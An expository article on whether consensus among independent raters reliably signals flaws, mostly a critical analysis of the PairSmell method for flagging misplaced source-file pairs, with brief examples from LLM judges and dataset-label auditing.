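# When several independent tools agree that a decision is flawed, are they right? Consensus among raters as a test for defects in software and in learned AI components

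## What does it mean for raters to agree that a decision is flawed?

Programmers divide a large system into modules, which are groups of source files that belong together, and usually give each module its own folder. Where to put each file is a design decision, and there is no authoritative answer to check it against. A modularization tool makes the same decision automatically, mostly from the dependencies between files. When several tools agree on a placement that differs from the programmers' choice, an engineer may suspect that the programmers chose badly. AI researchers reason the same way when several models agree on an answer that differs from a dataset label, or when several detectors report a fault in a trained network.

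In *PairSmell*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran four modularization tools on Kafka, an open-source system that passes streams of data between programs. All four tools put the files Processor.java and KTableFilter.java in one module. Kafka's developers keep them in separate folders, possibly because the files are meant for different users. KTableFilter is the code behind a single operation, filtering a table, according to Apache Kafka's developer ticket *Optimize KTable.filter() to reduce unnecessary traffic*. Processor is an interface, a template that outside programmers fill in to create their own processing steps, according to Apache Kafka's *Processor API* guide. A graph of dependencies between files does not record who is supposed to use them. The tools' agreement alone therefore cannot show whether they found a mistake or all lacked the same information.

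The case involves a recorded decision, several raters and a flag. The recorded decision is the choice already made and now under review, which here is two separate folders. A rater is any tool, program, model or person that gives a verdict on an item, and a flag is a verdict that the recorded decision is flawed. Each of the four tools produced its own grouping without access to the folders, and the flag came from comparing those groupings with the folders. Other raters are asked directly whether something is flawed. In *AdversaBench* (2026), a study of attacks on language models, each judge model decides whether a single response violates the expected behaviour.

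The same parts appear when the decision is a dataset label. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) examines the BEGIN dataset, where each item pairs a source text with a generated sentence and is labeled 1 if the sentence is consistent with the source and 0 if not. In one item, the source text describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the sentence reads "She is the nominee in 2016." The recorded label was 0. The raters were four language models with four prompts each, and their average probability for label 1 was 0.98. All sixteen combinations of model and prompt must have favored label 1, because even if fifteen gave it probability 1, the last must have given it more than one half to reach that average. Two experts then read the item and also chose 1.

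Sometimes a model's answer only appears to contradict the recorded one. On one problem from the physics benchmark PHYBench, the model GPT-5.6-Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the recorded answer was √6P/18. These are equal, but the program comparing them marked the model wrong. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, therefore had physicists assign each such case one of three causes: the model erred, the question or its recorded answer is defective, or the comparison failed.

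### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose someone knows the truth about 1,000 items, and one rater gives a verdict on each. The counts are invented.

| | Flawed items | Sound items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater flags the item | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Rater does not flag it | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are flawed, here 100 in 1,000, or 10 percent. The detection rate is the share of flawed items that the rater flags, here 80 in 100, or 80 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that it flags, here 90 in 900, or 10 percent. Precision is the share of flagged items that are flawed, here 80 in 170, or 47 percent. This rater classifies 89 percent of the items correctly, but more than half of its flags are wrong.

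An engineer who has to act on flags cares most about precision, which depends on how common flaws are as well as on the rater. If the same rater checks 1,000 items of which only 10 are flawed, it will flag 8 of those 10 along with 99 sound ones. Its precision drops to about 7 percent, although its detection rate and false-alarm rate are unchanged.

### Voting rules and two kinds of independence

Combining the verdicts of several raters requires a voting rule, such as majority, where more than half of the raters must flag an item, or unanimity, where all of them must. In the Kafka case, Zhong and colleagues show Processor.java beside seven files from another folder. All four tools group it with two of those files, and three of the four group it with each of the other five, so unanimity gives two flags and majority gives seven. PairSmell uses unanimity and treats the split pairs as ones that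 could reasonably go either way. With the same raters, any item flagged under unanimity is also flagged under majority, so unanimity never raises more false alarms or catches more flaws, and in practice it usually produces fewer of both. A rule can also be looser than majority. When Nahum and colleagues combine the verdicts of three crowd workers, they try a "strict" version in which a single worker's verdict of inconsistency decides the label.

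The value of either rule depends on how the raters' verdicts are related. Two raters are independent if one rater's verdict carries no information about the other's. Competent raters are never independent in this sense, since both respond to the same flaws. The useful notion is conditional independence, which means that once an observer knows whether an item is flawed, one rater's verdict gives no further information about the other's.

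Suppose a second rater has the same detection and false-alarm rates as the one above, and the two are conditionally independent. Both will flag 64 of the 100 flawed items (80 percent of 80 percent) and 9 of the 900 sound ones, for a total of 73. If each rater instead flagged 17 percent of the items independently and at random, they would both flag only about 29. The extra agreement is harmless because it comes from the flaws themselves. Problems arise when raters agree more often than the flaws can explain, that is, when their errors are correlated.

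### Agreement beyond chance

Raters agree when they give the same verdict, whether or not it is correct. Agreement can be measured without knowing the right answer, which explains its popularity and is also its main weakness. Even a single rater can consistently repeat its own verdicts and still be biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) asked 21 language models to choose the better of two answers, and repeated the trial with the answers in both orders. Two models from 2025, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reproduced their own verdicts with a reliability above 0.95, yet they favored answers in one position by 19 and 13 percentage points, respectively, relative to an even split. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly reproducible. A whole panel can also be wrong together. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges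 were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, a measure for two raters:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two raters give the same verdict, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each gave verdicts at its usual rates regardless of the item. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Fleiss's kappa handles larger panels. It averages the share of rater pairs that agree on each item, then corrects for chance using the panel's pooled verdict rates. *Analysing Agreement Among Different Evaluators in God Class and Feature Envy Detection* applied it to people and tools that look for these two well-known design faults in code, and found fair or poor agreement at best.

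Labels for kappa values, such as "fair", are conventions. *AdversaBench* describes values from 0.6 to 0.8 as moderate, while other papers call the same range substantial. A more serious problem is that when one verdict dominates, as it does wherever flaws are rare, chance agreement pₑ approaches observed agreement pₒ and kappa drops sharply. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives an example in which three language models served as annotators. In one category, all three judged nearly every answer "false", so their percentage agreement was high, but their kappa was low because they did not pick out the same exceptions.

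Kappa also doesn't measure whether the raters are right. In the next table, every rater has the same detection rate of 80 percent and false-alarm rate of 10 percent as before. The raters in the left-hand pair are conditionally independent, while those in the right-hand pair mostly make the same mistakes.

| | Separate errors: flawed items | Separate errors: sound items | Shared errors: flawed items | Shared errors: sound items |
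|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 64 | 9 | 76 | 86 |
| Only one flags | 32 | 162 | 8 | 8 |
| Neither flags | 4 | 729 | 16 | 806 |

Each rater flags 170 items in 1,000, so pₑ is 0.17² + 0.83², or about 0.72, for both pairs. The pair with separate errors agrees on 806 items and has a kappa of 0.31. The pair with shared errors agrees on 984 and has a kappa of 0.94, which is excellent on almost any scale. But the raters with shared errors are wrong together on 102 items (16 flaws that both miss and 86 sound items that both flag), compared with 13 for the other pair. When both of them flag an item, they are right about 47 percent of the time, almost the same as one of them alone. When both raters with separate errors flag an item, they are right 88 percent of the time, despite their poor kappa.

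Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that Cohen's and Fleiss's kappa do not adjust for accuracy, because two good raters agree often just by both being right. They build on an older measure, error consistency, which keeps the form of kappa but replaces pₑ with the agreement that two independent raters of the same accuracy would reach. For raters who are each right 89 percent of the time, that is 0.89² + 0.11², or 0.80. Error consistency is then about 0.01 for the pair with separate errors and 0.92 for the pair with shared errors, so it distinguishes the two cases where kappa does not. Computing it requires knowing the right answers.

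### What can be defective in a learned component

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. The term also covers the labels and settings that produced it. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) observe in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* that a network can misbehave even when its code has no bugs. They read 1,059 code changes, bug reports and forum posts and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, say a component has a fault when its behaviour is inadequate for its task and the root cause is a human error in development or training. Many such faults are silent, meaning they give no error message. One interviewee in the 2019 study had loaded image data with its dimensions in the wrong order, and the program still ran. *Why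 Attention Fails* (2025), a study of 555 reported problems, found that silent faults are more common in attention-based networks, which include today's language models, than in classic ones.

Developers seldom report wrong training labels as bugs. Humbatova and colleagues found the problem once in the posts and repositories they studied and twelve times in their interviews. Confirming that a label is wrong means having competent people relabel the item without seeing the recorded label or the raters' verdict. Nahum and colleagues had two experts do this separately and then discuss their differences, though both experts were co-authors. The experts relabeled only items where the models contradicted the recorded label. Nahum and colleagues assumed the other labels were correct, so they would have missed any error the models shared with the recorded label. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based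 argument classification* (2025) acknowledges the same gap. Its review of 46 contradicted labels found many annotator errors, but most of the contradictions were the models' mistakes. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) instead trains systems on the corrected labels and measures whether they improve. This tests the corrections as a group but doesn't show whether any single label is right.

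**Architecture and training settings** include the number and type of layers, the loss function that training minimizes, and the learning rate, which governs how large a step each update takes. Jahangirova and colleagues describe a network for predicting toxicity that gave zero whenever the true value was negative, because its output layer used ReLU, a function that turns every negative number into zero. The natural way to confirm such a fault is to repair it and see whether the network improves, but training is partly random, so one better run proves little. They therefore ran each faulty and repaired version 20 times. Where the symptom was poor performance, the worst repaired run had to be at least as good as the best faulty run, and the improvement had to be statistically significant and more than negligible in size. Of the 90 documented faults they tried to reproduce, 49 passed the checks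 for their type of symptom. Even a successful repair may not show which decision was bad. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) lists one four-layer network with both a wrong loss function and a poor learning rate, and a repair that changes both at once confirms only that the combination was faulty.

**Learned behaviour.** A component can also do the wrong thing on some class of inputs when nobody can point to a particular label or setting as the cause. Such a flaw is easiest to confirm when researchers can construct inputs with a known right answer. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that three models, all since superseded, tended to name the first event when asked which of two events happened second. When the researchers generated more questions of that form, each model failed on over 85 percent of them. On a common set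 of such questions, failure rates that high would make all three models wrong more than half the time, even if their errors overlapped as little as possible.

When no right answer can be constructed, people have to serve as the reference, so confirming a flaw also depends on people agreeing. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared the majority vote of three models with a human consensus on replies to users who show signs of psychosis. Agreement (kappa) was 0.74 overall but ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 depending on the criterion. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians judged the same 50 answers from medical AI systems. One found 52 percent appropriate and the other 70 percent, with a kappa of 0.47 between them. All four model judges were more lenient than the stricter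 clinician, but how serious an error that is depends on which clinician was right.

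## How does PairSmell turn agreement among tools into a flag?

PairSmell uses agreement among programs as its reference because there is no authoritative answer to check a design against. Zhong, Feitosa and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Characterizes Pairwise Modular Smells?* that "smell" is programmers' slang for a surface sign that usually points to a deeper problem. The "pair" is any two source files in a system, and the only question is whether they belong in the same module.

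Researchers have built modularization tools for nearly 30 years, but developers rarely adopt the results, because that would mean reorganizing the whole system. Zhong and colleagues cite one tool whose solution required moving up to 170 classes, even though the tool was designed to keep the effort low. Other methods detect faults in the existing modules, but often don't show developers what to change. For example, if several modules depend on one another in a circle, it may be unclear which dependency to break. A flag on a pair of files suggests a smaller change, such as moving one file.

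### From source code to four groupings

The method starts with a program called Depends, which reads the source code and records 13 kinds of dependency, such as one file calling a function in another. This produces a graph with files as nodes and dependencies as edges. For the version of Kafka that Zhong and colleagues studied, the graph has 747 nodes and 11,593 edges. Four tools then each take this same graph and assign every file to exactly one module.

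Two of the tools, WCA and LIMBO, build modules by merging smaller groups step by step. WCA merges the groups that score as most similar. LIMBO chooses the merger that loses the least information about the files' dependencies. According to *Analysis of Software Binaries for Reengineering-Driven Product Line Architecture* (2015), LIMBO then goes back over the mergers to find where it should have stopped.

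ACDC first looks for familiar patterns, such as a C source file and its matching header file. It then assigns each leftover file to the module that depends on it most, according to York University's description of the algorithm. FCA rearranges the table of dependencies so that as many as possible fall inside modules rather than between them.

Zhong and colleagues wanted tools that work on individual files in C, C++ and Java, and whose source code they could obtain. They chose WCA, LIMBO and ACDC, which had done well in earlier studies, and FCA, which was recent. Each tool also had to give the same result on every run, which ruled out Bunch, a well-known tool that searches for a good grouping partly at random.

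### The share of tools that join two files

The four groupings are hard to compare directly, because the tools have no common names for their modules. One tool's third module may have no counterpart in another tool's output. But every grouping gives a definite answer for any two files: they are either together or apart. For tool k and files i and j, PairSmell records this as

MRₖ(i, j) = 1 if tool k puts i and j in the same module, and 0 if it does not.

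MR stands for modular relation. Averaging over all m tools gives the share of them that join the pair:

Aᵢⱼ = (1/m) × [MR₁(i, j) + MR₂(i, j) + … + MRₘ(i, j)]

The co-association matrix is the table of these shares for all pairs of files. With four tools, each entry can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Kafka has 747 files, so its matrix covers 278,631 pairs.

If Aᵢⱼ is 1, all the tools join the two files, and PairSmell takes "together" as the apt relation. If Aᵢⱼ is 0, all the tools separate them, and the apt relation is "apart". PairSmell sets aside any pair with a value in between, because the tools don't all agree.

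### Comparing the tools with the folders

For the recorded decision, two files count as together only if they sit in the same lowest-level folder. A file in a folder and a file in one of its subfolders count as apart. In their 2026 follow-up, Zhong and colleagues warn that this rule can produce false alarms, because developers sometimes create subfolders just to keep a package tidy.

Comparing the matrix with the folders gives six possible outcomes:

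| | Files in the same folder | Files in different folders |
|---|---|---|
| All tools join them (A = 1) | No flag | InSep flag |
| Tools disagree (A between 0 and 1) | Set aside | Set aside |
| All tools separate them (A = 0) | InCol flag | No flag |

InSep is short for "inapt separated" and InCol for "inapt collocated". If D(i, j) is 1 when the developers keep two files in the same folder and 0 when they do not, then

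InSep = all pairs with D(i, j) = 0 and Aᵢⱼ = 1

InCol = all pairs with D(i, j) = 1 and Aᵢⱼ = 0

Zhong and colleagues give examples of both in the follow-up. Mahout, a machine learning library, has one file that collects frequent patterns and another that is a simple container for them. The first uses the second for its input and output, but the developers keep them in different folders, so the pair gets an InSep flag. In the messaging system Pulsar, one folder holds both a file that controls how long a program waits before retrying and a file with the basic code for receiving messages. The two files share only three terms, and all four tools separate them, so the pair gets an InCol flag.

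### An eight-file example

Zhong and colleagues first illustrate the idea with a small Java program that models a car, using only WCA and FCA. WCA leaves the file CarElement by itself, puts Body, Wheel and Engine in a second module, and puts Car in a third with the program's three "visitor" files, which perform operations on the parts. FCA instead puts CarElement, Body, Car and CarElementVisitor in one module and leaves the other four files out of it. Four of the 28 pairs show what can happen:

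| Pair | WCA | FCA | Share joining | Agreed relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarElementVisitor and Car | Together | Together | 1 | Together |
| CarElement and Wheel | Apart | Apart | 0 | Apart |
| CarElement and Body | Apart | Together | 0.5 | None |
| Body and Wheel | Together | Apart | 0.5 | None |

The example doesn't include folders, so it produces no flags. If the developers had put CarElementVisitor and Car in different folders, that pair would be an InSep. If they had put CarElement and Wheel in the same folder, that pair would be an InCol.

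Zhong and colleagues argue that both relations the tools agreed on make sense. CarElementVisitor and Car depend on each other directly, and also indirectly through the three car parts. CarElement and Wheel have only one direct dependency between them, which is weak in a program where most files are connected.

The second argument is less convincing than the first. Body has the same dependencies as Wheel in the published table, including the single one on CarElement, yet FCA puts Body with CarElement and leaves Wheel out. The table shows only whether dependencies exist, not their number or kind, so the two files may differ in ways that explain FCA's grouping. But if a single weak dependency justifies keeping Wheel apart from CarElement, it should also justify keeping Body apart.

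### The Kafka flags

In the Kafka case from the previous section, the matrix covers Processor.java and the seven files from another folder. All four tools join four of the 28 pairs. PairSmell doesn't flag two of those pairs because they are already in the same folder. It flags the other two, Processor with KTableFilter and Processor with KTableImpl, as InSep. The remaining 24 pairs have a value of 0.75, so PairSmell sets them aside.

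We can also infer from these numbers how the tools voted. No pair in this matrix has a value below 0.75, so no two tools separate the same pair. Suppose one tool separates two files, x and y. Any third file, z, must then be apart from at least one of them in that tool's grouping. Every other tool must therefore join x with y, and must also join z with whichever of the two it was apart from. This holds for every z, so the other tools must put all eight files in a single module.

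Three of the tools grouped all these files together, so only the fourth distinguished among them. On its own, the fourth tool would have produced the same two InSep flags, plus 19 InCol flags, because it splits up most of the seven files that share a folder. The other three tools blocked those 19 flags but added little support to the two that remained, because they grouped Processor with every other file in the example, not just KTableFilter.

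Zhong and colleagues' other Kafka example shows InCol. The file OffsetResetStrategy.java shares a folder with seven others, including Consumer.java and KafkaConsumer.java. All four tools separate it from each of the seven, so this one file produces seven flags. The tools do not fully agree on any pair among the other seven files. An engineer would do better to treat the seven flags as one question about where OffsetResetStrategy belongs. Such clusters are common, and across the projects in the study, a file with any InCol flag has 3.4 on average.

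### What unanimity leaves out

Zhong and colleagues chose unanimity to reduce the influence of any one tool's biases. They acknowledge that the agreed relations can still be wrong, and present a flag as a reason for developers to look more closely at a pair. The follow-up goes further and says that a relation on which the tools agree is "considered the ground truth". It also calls the process that produces these relations largely a black box, since a flag shows that the tools agreed but not why.

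The rule discards the roughly 96 percent of file pairs on which the tools disagree. The 20 projects in the original study have an average of about 359,000 pairs each, of which all four tools join only 194 and separate 15,375. The pairs they agree on yield an average of 164 InSep and 306 InCol flags per project.

The four tools rarely agree to keep two files apart. About 96 percent of the pairs in the study are joined by at least one tool, so at least one of the four must have joined nearly a quarter of all pairs. A tool that divided a system into ten equal modules would join only about a tenth. At least one tool must therefore be making some very large modules, as three of them seem to do in the first Kafka example. Developers spread their files over many folders, and only about 3 percent of pairs share one. If all four tools made modules that small, they would unanimously separate the great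 majority of pairs.

The size of the modules a tool makes affects the two kinds of flag differently. A tool that makes large modules puts most pairs of files together, so its vote to join two files is weak evidence that those two belong together. Its votes to separate files are more informative but rarer, so the tool blocks many potential InCol flags. A tool that makes small modules has the opposite effect. PairSmell ignores this difference because it counts each tool's vote equally.

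PairSmell sets aside every pair on which the tools disagree, so it can't show how reliable a majority is. In the matrix, a majority would be a value of 0.75 or more for joining and 0.25 or less for separating. Zhong and colleagues write that two files are very likely to belong together if most of the tools join them, but their rule treats a pair with three votes out of four the same as one with two. When they compare how often flagged and unflagged pairs change together, the pairs with three votes are among the unflagged. To test majority agreement, they would have to examine those pairs separately.

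Unanimity has one formal advantage over majority voting, which is that the agreed groups are always consistent. If every tool joins file A with B and B with C, then every tool also joins A with C. Majority votes can conflict. Suppose that one of three tools joins only A and B, another joins only B and C, and the third joins all three files. A majority then joins A with B and B with C but separates A from C, and no folder structure can satisfy all three results.

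### Where the idea comes from

PairSmell borrows its matrix from consensus clustering, a family of methods for combining several groupings of the same items. Clustering algorithms often disagree, even on the same data, and researchers hoped that a combination would be more reliable than any single result. *Ensemble Clustering via Co-association Matrix Self-enhancement* (2022) credits the co-association matrix to Ana Fred and Anil Jain. Zhong and colleagues also cite Fred and Jain's 2005 paper on combining clusterings. Fred and Jain treat each entry in the matrix as a measure of how similar two items are, then run another clustering algorithm on the matrix to produce one final grouping.

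In that approach, the values between 0 and 1 are useful because two items placed together in three of four groupings count as more similar than two placed together in only half. PairSmell keeps the matrix but omits the final step of producing a combined grouping. It uses only the extreme values, 0 and 1, to check a decision that people have already made.

Strehl and Ghosh (2002) mention that biologists used strict consensus, which requires full agreement, to combine evolutionary trees, and that the result typically had much less detail than the individual trees. Such a loss matters less for PairSmell because it doesn't have to produce a complete structure, but it provides no information about the pairs it leaves out.

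Software engineers had also used agreement between groupings before. In 2001, Mitchell and Mancoridis proposed *CRAFT*, a way to evaluate clustering tools when no correct answer is available. It groups a system's files many times, counts how often each pair ends up together, and lets the user set a threshold for that count. CRAFT starts a group with the pair that appears together most often, then keeps adding any file that meets the threshold with a file already in the group. When no more files qualify, it starts the next group. Two files can therefore end up in the same group without meeting the threshold with each other, if a chain of other files connects them.

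Mitchell and Mancoridis demonstrate this on a system with five modules, M1 to M5. In 100 runs, M1 and M2 were always together, as were M4 and M5. M3, which has the same connections to both groups, joined the first in 57 runs and the second in 43. CRAFT leaves M3 by itself to show that its position is unstable. PairSmell's rule would accept two pairs as together and four as apart, and would set aside the four pairs involving M3.

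With CRAFT, Mitchell and Mancoridis wanted a reference for judging the output of clustering tools. They argued that theirs was likely to be good because the algorithms had "reached a consensus". With PairSmell, Zhong and colleagues instead use the tools' consensus to judge developers' decisions.

The raters in CRAFT's main test were also much more alike. Mitchell and Mancoridis combined 100 runs on Swing, a Java library for building user interfaces, which has 413 classes. All ten algorithms they used were part of Bunch, the tool that Zhong and colleagues later excluded for its randomness. The combined grouping closely resembled the individual ones, with average similarity between 82.5 and 96.5 percent on three measures. This shows that the combined grouping summarized the 100 runs fairly, but not that any of the groupings was right.

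In the same paper, Mitchell and Mancoridis warn that Bunch may work poorly on event-driven systems, such as user interface code. Swing may well be such a system, and repeated runs of Bunch could agree about it while sharing that weakness. Mitchell and Mancoridis left the comparison with groupings made by people for future work.

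## Are the file pairs that PairSmell flags really flawed?

Zhong and colleagues had no authoritative answer to check PairSmell's flags against, so they looked for indirect evidence in the projects' change histories. If two files belong together, developers should often have to edit both at once, even when the files are in different folders.

The study covers 20 open-source projects from GitHub, 11 in Java and nine in C or C++. Each has at least 100 source files, two years of history and over 1,000 commits (sets of edits that a developer saves as one step). Zhong and colleagues took a snapshot of each project every two weeks for about a year and ran PairSmell on the 473 distinct snapshots. It produced 260,003 flags, 73,536 for InSep and 186,467 for InCol.

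These totals count a pair once for every snapshot in which PairSmell flags it. The latest versions of the projects contain 9,415 different flagged pairs, most of them in a few projects. Traffic, a caching proxy server, has 3,364 of the 6,127 InCol pairs. Almost all of the 3,288 InSep pairs are in Java projects, with 1,947 in HBase and Mahout alone, while the nine C and C++ projects have five in total.

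Zhong and colleagues report that, on average, 14.60 percent of a project's files belong to at least one InSep pair and 20.44 percent to at least one InCol pair. The InSep figure looks too high, because their percentages for the individual projects average about 11 percent, and their analysis of the flags over time gives 10.54 percent for the last snapshot.

### How often flagged files change together

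Two files co-change when the same commit alters both. Suppose developers edited one file in ten commits and another in six, and four of those commits included both files. The commit overlap rate (COR) is then 2 × 4 / (10 + 6), or 0.5. It would be 1 if the files always changed together and 0 if they never did. Code change overlap (CCO) is the number of lines changed in shared commits divided by the total number of lines changed in the two files. Developer overlap rate (DOR) is calculated like COR but counts developers instead of commits, so it is 1 if exactly the same developers edited both files.

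For each measure, Zhong and colleagues then calculate a ratio:

K = average overlap of flagged pairs / average overlap of comparable unflagged pairs

The comparable pairs are all other pairs of files in different folders for InSep, and all other pairs in the same folder for InCol. Over each project's last 100 commits, the average K for InSep was 2.86 for COR, 3.00 for CCO and 2.83 for DOR. Averaging these three values and subtracting 1 gives the headline result that InSep pairs co-change 190 percent more than other separated pairs. For InCol the values were 0.68, 0.55 and 0.71, so InCol pairs co-change 35 percent less than other pairs that share a folder.

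DOR doesn't really measure co-change, since the same people can edit two files without ever editing them in the same commit, but leaving it out makes little difference here. A bigger reservation is that K is a ratio, and in more than half of the projects the average COR for other separated pairs is close to zero, so files can have three times that overlap and still seldom change together. The averages also weight every project equally, so the one InSep pair in Kudu, a storage engine, can count as much as the 987 in Mahout.

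Zhong and colleagues repeated the analysis over the last 200 and 300 commits. The next table gives their effect sizes, the difference between flagged and unflagged pairs relative to how much the values vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A negative number means flagged pairs overlapped less than unflagged ones.

| Commits examined | InSep: COR | InSep: CCO | InSep: DOR | InCol: COR | InCol: CCO | InCol: DOR |
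|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.64 | −0.57 | −0.91 | −0.45 |
| 200 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| 300 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The InSep difference persists in all three windows. The InCol difference is statistically significant only over 100 commits and nearly disappears over 200 and 300. The last 100 commits are part of the last 300, so the earlier ones can't have shown a deficit nearly as large.

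Zhong and colleagues suggest that some InCol pairs may not have qualified as InCol earlier in the project's history. That is possible, and they could check it by using their snapshots to repeat the comparison with only the pairs that were flagged throughout. Without that check, the 35 percent figure describes one short window, and the evidence for InCol is much weaker than the evidence for InSep.

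### Would any two linked files look the same?

All four tools work from the same dependency graph, so we should expect them to join files that the graph connects. Most pairs of files in different folders are not connected. The 11 Java projects contain about 6.1 million pairs of files and 169,000 recorded dependencies, so at least 97 percent of the pairs have no direct dependency. The InSep comparison therefore compares a group that probably contains many linked pairs with one that contains very few.

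The 2026 follow-up, which covers the same 11 Java projects, supports this suspicion. Zhong and colleagues found that files in InSep pairs have a median of 41 outgoing dependencies, compared with 19.5 for other separated pairs. They also trained a model to predict which separated pairs have an InSep flag. It predicted a flag for 54 to 65 percent of the pairs with a direct dependency, depending on the number of data fields in the files, and for only 17 to 20 percent of those without. The gap is large, although these percentages are far higher than they would be in a whole project because the researchers deliberately included many InSep pairs in their sample.

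A dependency alone makes two files more likely to change together. *On the Link between Structural Dependencies and Software Changes* (Oliva, 2016) examined 45 Java projects from the Apache Software Foundation. When a file changed, a file that depended on it changed in the same commit a median of 31.7 percent of the time across projects, compared with 9.7 percent for a file that did not depend on it.

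These medians give a rough estimate of what K would be if the tools' agreement added no information beyond the dependency itself. If every InSep pair and 3 percent of the other separated pairs had a direct dependency, the InSep pairs would co-change 31.7 percent of the time and the others about 10.4 percent (0.03 × 31.7 + 0.97 × 9.7), so K would be 3.1. If only 60 percent of InSep pairs had a dependency, K would be 2.2. The study's actual K values were between 2.8 and 3.0.

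This estimate is crude because Oliva uses a different measure of co-change and includes files that share a folder, which may raise both medians. But it shows that much of the InSep result, and perhaps all of it, could come from ordinary dependencies.

To settle this, the study would have needed a control group of pairs that have a dependency and sit in different folders, but that at least one tool did not join. If InSep pairs co-changed more than those, the tools' agreement would be informative beyond the dependency and the folder separation. Such pairs should be plentiful, since Kafka alone has 11,593 recorded dependencies and only 93 InSep flags.

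The tools might well pass this test, because dependencies differ greatly in how much they matter. *The Link between Dependency and Cochange* (Geipel and Schweitzer, 2012) reports that about half of all dependencies in Java software never take part in a co-change, and that a small percentage account for the vast majority of co-changes. A method that identified those few would be valuable. However, Geipel and Schweitzer conclude that dependencies alone are an unreliable basis for judging how easily software can change, and PairSmell's tools use only dependencies.

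Oliva also tried to predict which linked files would change together, using the number of dependencies of each kind and the length of any indirect path between the files. In ten projects, the predictions scored between 0.52 and 0.76, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The modularization tools look at the whole graph, so they could do better, but nobody has shown that they do.

Zhong and colleagues also don't break down the results by how many tools agreed. If agreement is evidence, co-change among linked files in different folders should increase as the number of tools joining them goes from none to four. It would also help to know K for each tool on its own. If one tool's flags did as well as the unanimous ones, running the other three would only reduce the number of flags.

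### Is co-change a sign of a flaw?

In the follow-up, Zhong and colleagues defend PairSmell by pointing out that a smell need not indicate a real problem. Programmers treat a long function as a smell, for example, although some long functions are fine. Zhong and colleagues add that smells that cause no extra maintenance work are not true problems. This standard is reasonable, but the case for PairSmell then depends on whether co-change between folders makes maintenance harder.

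When two files in different places keep changing together, the design is often flawed, because a developer who edits one may not realize that the other needs a matching edit. But some files have to change together even in a good design. If Kafka's developers change the Processor interface, they may have to change code that uses it, yet they could still have good reasons to keep the interface in its own folder.

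Moving files also doesn't remove their dependencies. Zhong and colleagues describe an InSep pair in Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets. The paired files, LocatedBlocks and NamenodeFsck, both depend on the files Block and LocatedBlock. A change to Block could force developers to edit both files in the pair, whichever folders they are in. Putting the pair in one folder might make developers less likely to forget the second edit, but they would still have to make it.

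The argument for InCol has a further gap. K shows that, over 100 commits, these pairs co-changed less than other files in the same folder. They may still have co-changed much more than files in different folders. If so, moving them into separate folders would create more of the cross-folder changes that the InSep analysis treats as harmful.

Co-change may also be a poor guide to what developers see as related. *An Empirical Study on the Developers' Perception of Software Coupling* (Bavota, Dit and colleagues, 2013) asked 76 people to rate how strongly pairs of classes were connected, on a scale from 1 to 5. Twelve were active developers of the three Java programs under study, and most of the rest were students. The pairs were those with the highest and lowest scores on four measures: method calls in the source code, calls recorded while the program ran, similar words in names and comments,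 and co-change. Similarity of words matched the ratings best.

The participants rated how related the classes were and did not judge whether they were in the wrong place. Still, the result suggests that the evidence PairSmell's tools use and the evidence Zhong and colleagues test them against both leave out some of what developers notice.

InCol pairs share less vocabulary than other pairs in the same folder, which gives some support to the flag. Zhong and colleagues measured how similar the files in each pair are in the terms they use, and found a median of 0.09 for InCol pairs and 0.26 for the others, but the effect size was below 0.2. This evidence seems partly separate from the four tools' results, because the tools work from dependencies and not from the text of the code. The two still overlap, because code that calls a function must repeat its name, so linked files share some words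 automatically.

Files can belong together without sharing words or dependencies. In the database IoTDB, one InCol pair is a file that checks clients' identities and a file that formats messages. They have one term in common, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that the developers may have been wrong to put them together. But the folder is called "mqtt", the name of a messaging protocol, and both files may well be there because they support it.

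### Why do developers contradict 84.5 percent of "together" verdicts?

Of the 194 pairs that all four tools join in the average project, developers keep 164 (84.5 percent) in different folders. Of the 15,375 pairs that all the tools separate, developers keep 306 (2.0 percent) together. Zhong and colleagues infer that developers are more inclined to separate closely related files than to put unrelated ones in the same folder.

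This inference ignores how rarely any two files share a folder:

| Pairs | Average per project | Share in the same folder |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 359,000 | 2.4% |
| All four tools join them | 194 | 15.5% |
| All four tools separate them | 15,375 | 2.0% |

Developers keep 97.6 percent of all file pairs in different folders, so they would disagree with most of the tools' decisions to put two files together even if the tools had picked the pairs at random. But pairs that all the tools put together are six times as likely as the average pair to share a folder, so the tools' agreement reflects something that also matters to developers.

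This is much less clear for "apart" verdicts. If they were unrelated to the developers' folders, we would expect about 370 InCol flags per project, not far from the actual 306. This suggests that files that all four tools separate are almost as likely to share a folder as any other two files, although the figures pool 20 very different projects and the relationship could be stronger within some of them.

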